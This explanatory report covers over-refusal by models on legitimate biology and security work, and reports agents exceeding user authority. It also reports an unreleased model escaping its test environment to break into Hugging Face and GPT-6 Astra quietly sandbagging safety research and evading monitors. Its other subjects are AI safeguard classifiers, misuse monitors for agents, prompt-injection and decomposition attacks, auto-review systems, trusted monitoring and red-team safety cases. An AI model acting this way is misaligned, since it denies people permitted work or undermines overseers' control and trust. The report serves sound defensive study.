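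Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update mainly helped people whose questions had little to do with dangerous topics, and it changed little for vaccine researchers.

Anthropic didn't report how often the classifier missed harmful requests before or after the update. It said only that it had verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Raising the threshold could also cut fallbacks by 85%, so that drop alone doesn't show that the classifier improved. The new rules and training data make an improvement likely, but the evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic had reported how many of the same harmful prompts each version caught.

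In August, the 85% fall referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If harmless requests like these made up 90 of every 100 original fallbacks and the other 10 stayed blocked, an 85% fall among the 90 would reduce the total by only about 77%.

### Measuring both kinds of error

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how often a model refuses dangerous biology questions and how often it answers harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 experts with PhDs. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval.

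| Set | Prompts | Contents | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow group of topics with the highest risk, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to risky subjects | Everyone |

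The researchers combined the first two sets into a "refuse" score, the share of those prompts that a model correctly declines. The third set gives a "permit" score, the share it correctly answers. They gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times, in English and without jailbreaks. A block by the developer's safety system counted as a refusal, and three language models voted on the remaining responses.

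Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most permit scores were above 98%, but Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest at 76.3%, refusing about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts. The wrongly refused prompts clustered around risky subjects, so a general biology student would probably see fewer refusals than that score suggests.

Marshall and colleagues also found that developers can improve one score without hurting the other. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its permit score changed by no more than about two points. A single theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Better training examples on that theme might remove many of the misses without lowering the blocking threshold for everything else.

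A high refuse score on BioTIER doesn't mean that a model serves working biologists well, because the score counts a refusal as correct even for the 149 dual-use prompts that verified researchers should be able to use. The benchmark also records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, so an inaccurate answer to a dangerous question counts the same as an accurate one.

A developer would learn even less from a single refusal rate. On a test with equal numbers of harmless, borderline and dual-use prompts, a model that refuses 30% of each kind has the same overall rate as one that refuses 90% of the dual-use prompts and nothing else. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 47 groups of three research prompts. Within each group, the task framing stays the same and only the level of risk changes.

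#### Changes after release

SecureBio now repeats its tests regularly because developers keep changing their safeguards after launch. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, which is about 28 more harmless prompts answered, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. Anthropic had given Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, so this result provides some of the evidence that was missing in August, although it concerns a later change and only direct questions. Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 refused far more harmless prompts than any model in the original study.

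Grok 4.7's scores moved differently. Its refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% during October, while its permit score, already high, rose slightly. A looser threshold or narrower coverage would produce this pattern. In both cases, the number of blocks by the developer's system changed, which suggests that the change was in the surrounding safeguards rather than the model itself.

### The burden on defenders and biologists

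Security professionals complain that strict models hamper defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate. The refusal rate reached 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer harder to attack).

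The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to have made the models more likely to refuse. The models all date from 2024, and the refusal counts include evasive or generic answers. The study is good evidence of how the problem arises, but not of how often current models refuse.

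Reports about Fable 5 suggest the problem continued. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche said a request for secure code was enough to trigger a fallback. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that routine incident response and forensic tasks also went to the weaker model. Anthropic's published categories list secure coding, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, so these were probably false positives under its own rules. These individual reports from the launch period can't establish how common such errors were.

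A refusal during an attack can be especially damaging. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Most organisations would have found the switch harder. Bianco advises security teams to track refusal rates and keep another model ready.

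In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris argued that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, while attackers could use open or foreign models. She wanted developers to remove the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders, but accepted that others should stay.

The comparison with open models affects both sides of the threshold rule. If an open model can do a task as well as Fable, blocking Fable prevents little harm. Defenders can use the open model too, but they lose time setting it up, so the developer should usually allow the request. If Fable is far ahead, defenders lose more from a block, but an attacker who got through would also do more harm. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for routine tasks and weakest for abilities that only the newest models have.

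Anthropic replies that broad safeguards let it release the model safely and quickly, and that it will keep blocking high-risk dual-use work until it can better identify trustworthy users. This is a reasonable defence of strict safeguards at launch, but it weakens with every month that routine defensive work stays blocked.

Biologists have a similar complaint. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who described his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Boyle co-authored the benchmark that LatchBio was introducing. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on both routine research and tasks with a concealed biological hazard, so an agent will do badly if it refuses everything or never looks for hazards.

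### Reducing the number of false positives

Better training data can reduce false alarms without adding safeguard compute when people use the model. A developer can collect harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocked, add similar examples and retrain, as Anthropic did for biology. This takes expert time, and it works best when the text of safe requests differs from that of dangerous ones. More data won't help a classifier determine whether a penetration tester has a client's permission if the request doesn't contain that information.

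#### A second look before blocking

The next option is to check flagged requests again with more compute. In the opening example, suppose a second check clears 90% of the false positives and confirms 95% of the harmful requests. The developer now blocks 490 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. Even if each second check used as much compute as answering 20 requests, the 5,000 checks would add only 1% to total compute.

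The harm from mistaken clearances can still outweigh the benefit. The second check prevents 4,410 refusals, worth $44,100, but lets through five more harmful requests. It is worthwhile only if each of those requests does less than $8,820 of damage. If the damage would be greater, the developer needs a more accurate second check or has to lower the first threshold so that the cascade catches more of them.

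*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a second check that uses little compute. After Claude responds, the system asks it to assess the conversation's safety and give a priority score for human review. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

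That rate suits a review queue, where staff can start with the highest priorities and users don't notice mistakes. Automatic blocking at that rate across all 10 million requests would interrupt about 100,000 legitimate ones. The assessment also comes after the response, so a developer using it to block would have to hold back flagged answers until the assessment was ready. Zhang and colleagues report that the assessment has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers, which could reduce false positives at the first check.

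#### Fallback and verified users

Falling back to a weaker model makes each mistake less costly but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose answering a harmful request causes $10,000 in damage, the weaker model would provide half the help, and a fallback costs a legitimate user $1, compared with $10 for a refusal. The developer should then answer normally when the probability of harm is below 0.02%, fall back between 0.02% and 0.18%, and refuse above that. Fallback is most useful for doubtful requests. It also allows a wider safety margin than refusal, provided that the weaker model is much less dangerous.

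Verifying users takes the most staff time, but it provides evidence that isn't in the request. In the example, a flagged request has a 2% chance of being harmful. If vetted users are a thousandth as likely to be attackers, the chance for them falls to about 0.002%. If a harmful request would do $10,000 of damage, the developer should refuse an unvetted user and answer a vetted one. If it would do $1 million of damage, the threshold for refusing is 0.001%, so the developer should refuse both.

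## Reviewing agents' work with a second model

Most of the classifiers described so far judge one request or one exchange. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a monitor may have to read many of them before it can recognise a crime. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated agent session of 72 messages. Among unrelated, harmless requests, the user asks the agent to find a company's staff portal, draft an email from the IT department, open an email account, send the email to employees, save the replies and log in to the portal. An office manager might make several of these requests, but together they are a phishing attack. The agent commits to sending the email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

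If a monitor flags this session at message 71, the developer can close the account, but nobody can get the data back. Monitors for agents therefore need to process a lot of text and sometimes return a result before the agent's next action runs.

### The cost of reading a long session

Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of monitoring a session as

*cost* = *p*(in) × Σ *Rₜ* + *p*(out) × *S* × Σ *Wₜ*.

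At each point *t* where the monitor gives a verdict, it reads *Rₜ* tokens and writes *Wₜ*. Each input token costs *p*(in) and each output token costs *p*(out). The developer samples each verdict *S* times to get a steadier average.

A monitor that rereads the whole history at each of *N* equal-length steps reads *N*(*N* + 1)/2 steps' worth of text in total, which gives the earlier figure of 210 for 20 steps. For long sessions this is about *N*²/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the amount the monitor reads.

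Suppose each step has 1,000 tokens and reading costs $1 per million tokens. In this example, the provider caches text the monitor has already read and charges a tenth of the normal price for it.

| Steps in the session | Reading each step once | Rereading everything, no caching | Rereading everything, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.05 | $1.28 | $0.17 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $5.05 | $0.60 |
| 200 | $0.20 | $20.10 | $2.19 |
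| 400 | $0.40 | $80.20 | $8.38 |

Caching cuts the cost by nearly 90% in the longer sessions, but the cost still almost quadruples between 200 and 400 steps. The saving depends on the start of the monitor's input staying the same, so if the developer shortens the history by rewriting it at each step, the servers have to process it again.

When reading is this cheap, the cost of the reviewer's output also matters. At $5 per million output tokens, 100 verdicts of 100 tokens each cost 5 cents. Pramod and colleagues note that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the output ten to a hundred times longer. At ten times the length, the verdicts cost 50 cents, almost as much as the cached reading, and averaging five samples would raise that to $2.50.

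The agent also rereads its own history at each step, so its bill grows in the same way. If a monitor reads the same text at the same points and benefits equally from caching, the ratio of its reading costs to the agent's equals the ratio of the two models' prices, however long the session lasts. A monitor at $1 per million tokens would add about 10% to the reading costs of an agent at $10. A developer can reduce the cost further by reviewing fewer steps. Reviewing every tenth step of a 100-step session costs 55 cents even without caching, but the agent can then take nine steps between reviews.

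### Catching harm in time

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 simulated transcripts to test monitors against two threats. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, as in the phishing example. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it.

The benchmark measures whether a monitor flags an attack and whether its first flag falls inside the harm window. This window starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends with the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In the phishing example, it runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition attacks and only two for injections.

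The 17 configurations differ in how much they read, how often they give a verdict, and whether they judge the content of the conversation or the agent's latest action. Fourteen are prompts for general language models. The other three use ready-made safety classifiers: Llama Guard 4 with two lists of rules, and Qwen3Guard. The table shows four of the prompts running on Google's Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless sessions.

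| What the monitor does | Decomposition attacks caught | First flag inside the window | Injections caught | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads everything and judges the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | n/a |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
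| Extracts suspicious quotes, then judges those | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the history takes more compute but catches about 15 more decomposition attacks in every 100. For injections, what the monitor judges matters more than whether it reads the history. Every injection transcript contains the attacker's instruction, even when the agent ignores it and the session is harmless. A monitor that judges the content reacts to the instruction in both cases, and on Gemma it could only flag at least 63% of harmless sessions or flag nothing at all. Asking the same model to judge the agent's action instead solved this problem without giving it more to read.

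The timing results are probably better than they look. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and 18 of the 21 the researchers examined concerned preparation, such as drafting the phishing email. A developer that wants to stop an attack would often want such a flag. But the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of decomposition attacks flagged inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

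A 10% false positive rate is also far too high for most services, since it would interrupt one in ten harmless sessions. When the researchers tried a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of prompt and threat had no usable threshold on Gemma. Monitors also flagged many sessions in which the agent had refused to do anything harmful. With prompts that judge actions, they flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions on most models, so reviewers would spend much of their time on attacks that had already failed.

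The benchmark offers some guidance on monitor size. On decomposition attacks, a model with only 2 billion parameters separated harmful sessions from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole history. On injections, the AUROC of the action-judging prompt fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. More computation can also be wasted. One model with its default settings used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score, writing more than three times as many tokens while its accuracy fell from excellent to chance. The researchers suggest checking how many different scores a monitor gives, because a sudden drop in that number reveals this failure.

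One Gemma model wrote all the simulated sessions, and language models labelled when the harm began. The attackers also didn't adapt to the monitors, so a determined attacker would probably get past them more often.

### A probe that reads each token once

A probe doesn't have to reread the session because it uses activations the agent's model has already computed. The cyber probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam also keeps a small running memory, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the latest token. The compute it needs therefore grows in proportion to session length, although it slows a real server more than expected from its operation count.

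The training data came from 52,387 agent conversations with a median length of nearly 19,000 tokens. About half came from deployment, and most of the rest came from an automated attacker that could send messages, alter the agent's tool results and return to an earlier point after a refusal. A language model then divided each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. It labeled each chunk as harmful or harmless by working through a fixed series of policy questions.

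Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk along with the conversation before it. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate dataset, then ran both monitors on 6,282 new sessions.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
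| Harmful sessions with at least one flag | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions with at least one flag | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's advantage is in finding the harmful part of a session. Kimi K3 did almost as well at choosing which sessions somebody should review at this setting, but with thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, it caught 64.9% of harmful ones and the probe caught 80.2%. Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks occurred within harmful sessions, which makes them less serious than they look. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those sessions, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in completely harmless sessions.

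The test may favour the probe, because the same process labelled both the probe's training data and the test data. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. A language model trained on the same million labels might close much of the gap, but it would still cost far more to run.

The probe didn't always raise an alert early enough to prevent harm. In 1,865 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, its first alert came before or during the first harmful chunk. The first alert came later in 795 sessions, and the probe never raised one in the other 168. The first harmful chunk is sometimes the user's request, so a later alert may still come before the agent acts, but a developer shouldn't rely on this probe alone to stop an irreversible action.

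Long sessions give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some with about a million tokens, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 flagged one. The comparison is uneven because the probe checked every token, while Kimi K3 evaluated whole sessions with its own threshold. The probe's 0.56% is much lower than the 5.4% in the main test, which included harmless sessions that were hard to distinguish from attacks.

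Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three language models on single requests, using 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless questions about security. All three language models scored higher than the probe at false positive rates below 10%, although some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. At the thresholds described above, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless questions, while the language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 76.7% and flagged 3.3%. The results suggest using a probe to watch long sessions and a language model to judge short requests or check the probe's alarms.

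### Reviewing only the risky actions

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex originally relied on users to approve risky actions. People soon stop reading the approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of them, and some users turned them off. Both companies now offer a second model that reviews actions on the user's behalf, and both limit its reviews to actions that could do real damage.

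| Treatment | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project | Anything inside the sandbox, a restricted area on the user's computer |
| Quick check | Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | None |
| Full review | Actions that the quick check flags | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
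| Refusal in all cases | Sending secrets or private code to outsiders | Actions that the reviewer rates critical |

#### Claude Code

Edits inside a project are allowed without review because a programmer can inspect and reverse them with version control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews riskier actions in up to two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. Only the last instruction changes between the two stages, so the second can reuse almost all the cached input.

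| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempted data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the mistakes are independent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by telling the agent to look for a safer way to continue when it is blocked, instead of stopping. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system hands control back to the user.

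The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had asked, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. A developer could reduce such mistakes on production databases, where they matter most, by letting the quick check's verdict stand and asking the user to confirm any action it flags. This would add interruptions for only a few actions.

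The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps injected instructions in tool results away from it. It also takes less compute, a fifth as much if the messages and actions make up a fifth of the session. Anthropic found that including the rest made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

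Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People may be more careful when their own projects are at risk. But the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, which fits the theory that frequent requests wear down attention. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Because the testers did badly even early in a session, a company following that advice should give the reviewer time and an explanation of what the command would do.

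Better information also improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more detail about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much less favourable stress test, in which auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority. This is a secondhand account of artificial scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often the system fails in ordinary use. Only 160 of the 253 actions in the test were of the kind that the classifier reads. The others pass freely, so improving the classifier would not help with them.

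#### Codex

In Codex, a second model reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these are requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as blocked network connections and edits outside permitted folders. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, explains that the reviewer rates each action low, medium, high or critical. Low and medium actions can go ahead if policy allows, and high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user. The reviewer always denies critical actions, even if the user has authorised them.

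*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its results with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

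OpenAI also avoids most of the rereading by reviewing only 7.2% of actions. In the earlier 100-step example, a monitor that reread the whole history at every step would cost $5.05 in total without caching. Reviewing 7.2% of the steps, evenly spread, would reduce that to about 36 cents.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletions and tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real sessions.

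Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which also attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards, to compare Claude's auto mode directly with OpenAI's Auto-review. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the latest Claude models also resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test shows little about Anthropic's classifier. It shows more about Auto-review, because 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against Sol without a reviewer. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, though OpenAI has since updated it.

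Neither system reviews ordinary edits to a project, where an agent could introduce a security flaw. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes automated review of finished code as a complement to monitoring actions. This review can run once per proposed change instead of once per edit, so it requires much less rereading.

### Monitoring a company's own agents

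AI companies also use agents to write their code, run experiments and train new models. Even without a human attacker, these agents might sabotage safety research or try to escape their restrictions. Fortune (2026) attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with another internal model, trained to work for long periods on difficult tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and tests before deployment had missed some of its failures. OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low-severity.

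The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex aren't enough to guard against a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or could do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

#### Trusted monitoring and the audit budget

If a company doubts its strongest model, a second copy of that model is a questionable reviewer, because the copy may have the same fault or deliberately let misconduct pass. In trusted monitoring, the company instead uses a weaker model that it considers unlikely to misbehave to review the work. The weaker model usually costs less to run, but it may not understand clever sabotage, so people examine the sessions it rates most suspicious.

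Staff can examine only a limited number of sessions, called the audit budget, and this determines the monitor's threshold. If a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and its staff can audit 50, the monitor should flag the most suspicious 0.5%. A better monitor puts more of the harmful sessions among those 50. A lower threshold doesn't help unless the company also hires more reviewers.

Companies do much of this monitoring offline, so the monitor needs to read each finished session only once. This works for sabotaged research, which a company can often repair if it discovers the problem quickly. Offline review comes too late to prevent theft of the model's weights or an attack on another company, so agents with enough access to do either need live checks on the relevant actions.

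#### What internal monitoring costs

Suppose each of the 10,000 sessions is like the 100-step session above, and the agent reads its own history at $10 per million tokens, with the same caching discount. This reading costs about $6 per session, or $60,000 a day, not counting the tokens the agent writes. The monitor flags 0.5% of the sessions it reads, and each audit takes 20 minutes of a person's time at $100 an hour.

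| Plan | Monitor's reading per day | Audits per day | Total, compared with the agents' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, every session, monitor at $1 per million tokens | $1,000 | $1,667 | 4.4% |
| Offline, every session, monitor at $10 per million tokens | $10,000 | $1,667 | 19.4% |
| Live, every step, monitor at $1 per million tokens | $6,000 | $1,667 | 12.8% |
| Offline, a random tenth of sessions, monitor at $1 per million tokens | $100 | $167 | 0.4% |

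With a cheap offline monitor, human reviewers cost more than compute. Halving the number of false alarms would then save almost as much as getting the monitor for free. The last plan is the cheapest, but it would leave nine out of ten harmful sessions unreviewed. To save money, a company could instead reduce coverage only for agents that have no access to training code, model weights or the monitoring system.

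OpenAI has disclosed one of the few real figures for monitoring overhead. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the overhead of about 20% applies to all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, and to all use of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's size or how often it rereads a session. The overhead could come from a monitor that uses a fifth as much compute per token as the agent and reads everything the agent reads, or from one that uses as much compute per token as the agent and reads a fifth of it, and these would protect the company very differently.

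Reports on how well offline monitoring works had similar gaps in early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to have published any. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged artificial attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged session before a person sees it. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every session that employees had flagged independently, which isn't very reassuring if employees notice only the obvious cases.

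The missing numbers matter because losses at each stage multiply. If monitors cover 95% of sessions, flag 80% of the harmful ones, pass 90% of those flags to a person, and the person recognises the harm 75% of the time, the company catches 51% of harmful sessions. An outsider who heard only the 80% figure would think the system works much better than it does. To judge a scheme, outsiders need the success rate for each stage, the coverage for each kind of internal use, and the delay between an attack and its discovery.

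#### Reading the model's reasoning

Internal monitors can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that this can be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its action classifier for a good reason, but a company can use both methods. A live check can judge the action without seeing the agent's explanations, and an offline monitor can look for bad intentions in the reasoning. The offline monitor needs more compute because it has more text to read.

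Models' written reasoning may become less dependable for reviewers as models improve. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors in tests that mostly instructed them to try. In its overall evaluations, however, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The tests are therefore evidence that such models can evade the monitors, but much weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

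In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, without such instructions, sometimes did worse work on safety research and told no one. For instance, it abandoned solutions that worked. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour.

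A monitor that looks for dangerous actions is poorly suited to this problem because abandoning an approach is a normal part of research and involves no forbidden command. OpenAI measured the difference by comparing similar tasks with different descriptions. A company could do this regularly by running a small sample of its research tasks twice, once under each description. If the sampled tasks were of average length, repeating 2% of tasks would increase the agents' compute use by about 2%. This is less than half the compute added by any plan in the table that covers every session.

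## Testing whether protection matches the stakes

Before accepting a tiered scheme, a regulator, a large customer or the company's own board needs to know whether it sorts requests correctly, how well each tier resists determined attackers, and what an attacker can get from the weakest tier. They also need evidence that the results still hold after release and that someone outside the company has checked them. Testing in this order makes sense because a well-defended biology tier doesn't help if dangerous biology questions are sorted into another tier.

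Lenient tiers also need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on the model's inability to help enough to be dangerous from cases based on safeguards that would stop the misuse. A developer that applies few checks to a cheaper model is relying on inability, so it should publish the capability tests that support this.

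### Whether the sorting works

A developer can test the sorting by submitting requests that experts have rated as dangerous and counting how many reach the strict tier. It should submit each request twice, once in plain words and once disguised, because Google's cyber probe missed far more attacks after another model had reworded them. It should also break the results down by severity, because if 95 of 100 dangerous requests reach the strict tier, the other five could be the mildest or the worst.

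User tiers need different tests. Testers could apply for trusted access with weak credentials, or use a vetted account as if they had stolen it and measure how long the developer takes to notice.

Attackers can also target the routing step of a cascade, which decides whether a request goes on to a stronger model. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) demonstrated this on cascades that answer questions, not on safeguard cascades, but a developer should still include the routing step in its own tests.

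### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A red team is a group of people whom a developer pays to break its safeguards. The number of hours they need means little by itself, since 40 hours of work might deter a bored teenager but not a criminal group. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could turn those hours into an estimate of harm. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of risk, and it makes three claims:

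- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one identified route to large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- While the safeguards and procedures are in place, the added risk stays below the limit. Tests give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, and the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month.
- The developer will keep the safeguards working for as long as the assistant is available.

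Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. The red team can reword the requests, split them up, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks, as real attackers could. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. The developer then plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent.

Some safeguards would distort this test. Banning testers' accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer instead adds hours to their totals, based on how long a separate team takes to get round a ban. The developer also retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. During the test, it also retrains them after every three fulfilled requests, because a tester with a working jailbreak could otherwise get through the whole set of requests before the next update.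 The number is three because experts in the example judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day.

The expected damage per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how many hours attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds. Safeguards reduce *R* by making the same progress take longer. Some attackers then give up before they succeed.

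#### A worked example

Suppose 20 people a year attempt a crime that does $10 million of damage if it succeeds. The crime takes 800 hours of work without the model and 300 hours with the unguarded model, and anyone who puts in the hours succeeds. Experts think that 20% of attackers would spend 300 hours, and that this share halves with every additional 150 hours. In the strict tier, the red team needs 300 hours to get the answers, plus ten hours for each of five account bans, so evading the safeguards takes 350 hours, compared with 50 hours in the lenient tier.

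| Situation | Hours needed in total | Attackers who would spend them | Expected damage a year | Damage the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 800 | 2% | $4 million | None |
| Unguarded model | 300 | 20% | $40 million | $36 million |
| Strict tier | 650 | 4% | $8 million | $4 million |
| Lenient tier | 350 | 16% | $32 million | $28 million |

If the limit on added harm is $5 million a year, the strict tier passes. But if attackers can get the same answers through the lenient tier, the whole scheme adds $28 million of harm a year and fails. In this example, a safeguard that took 500 hours to evade would remove all the added harm, because the model would no longer save attackers any time.

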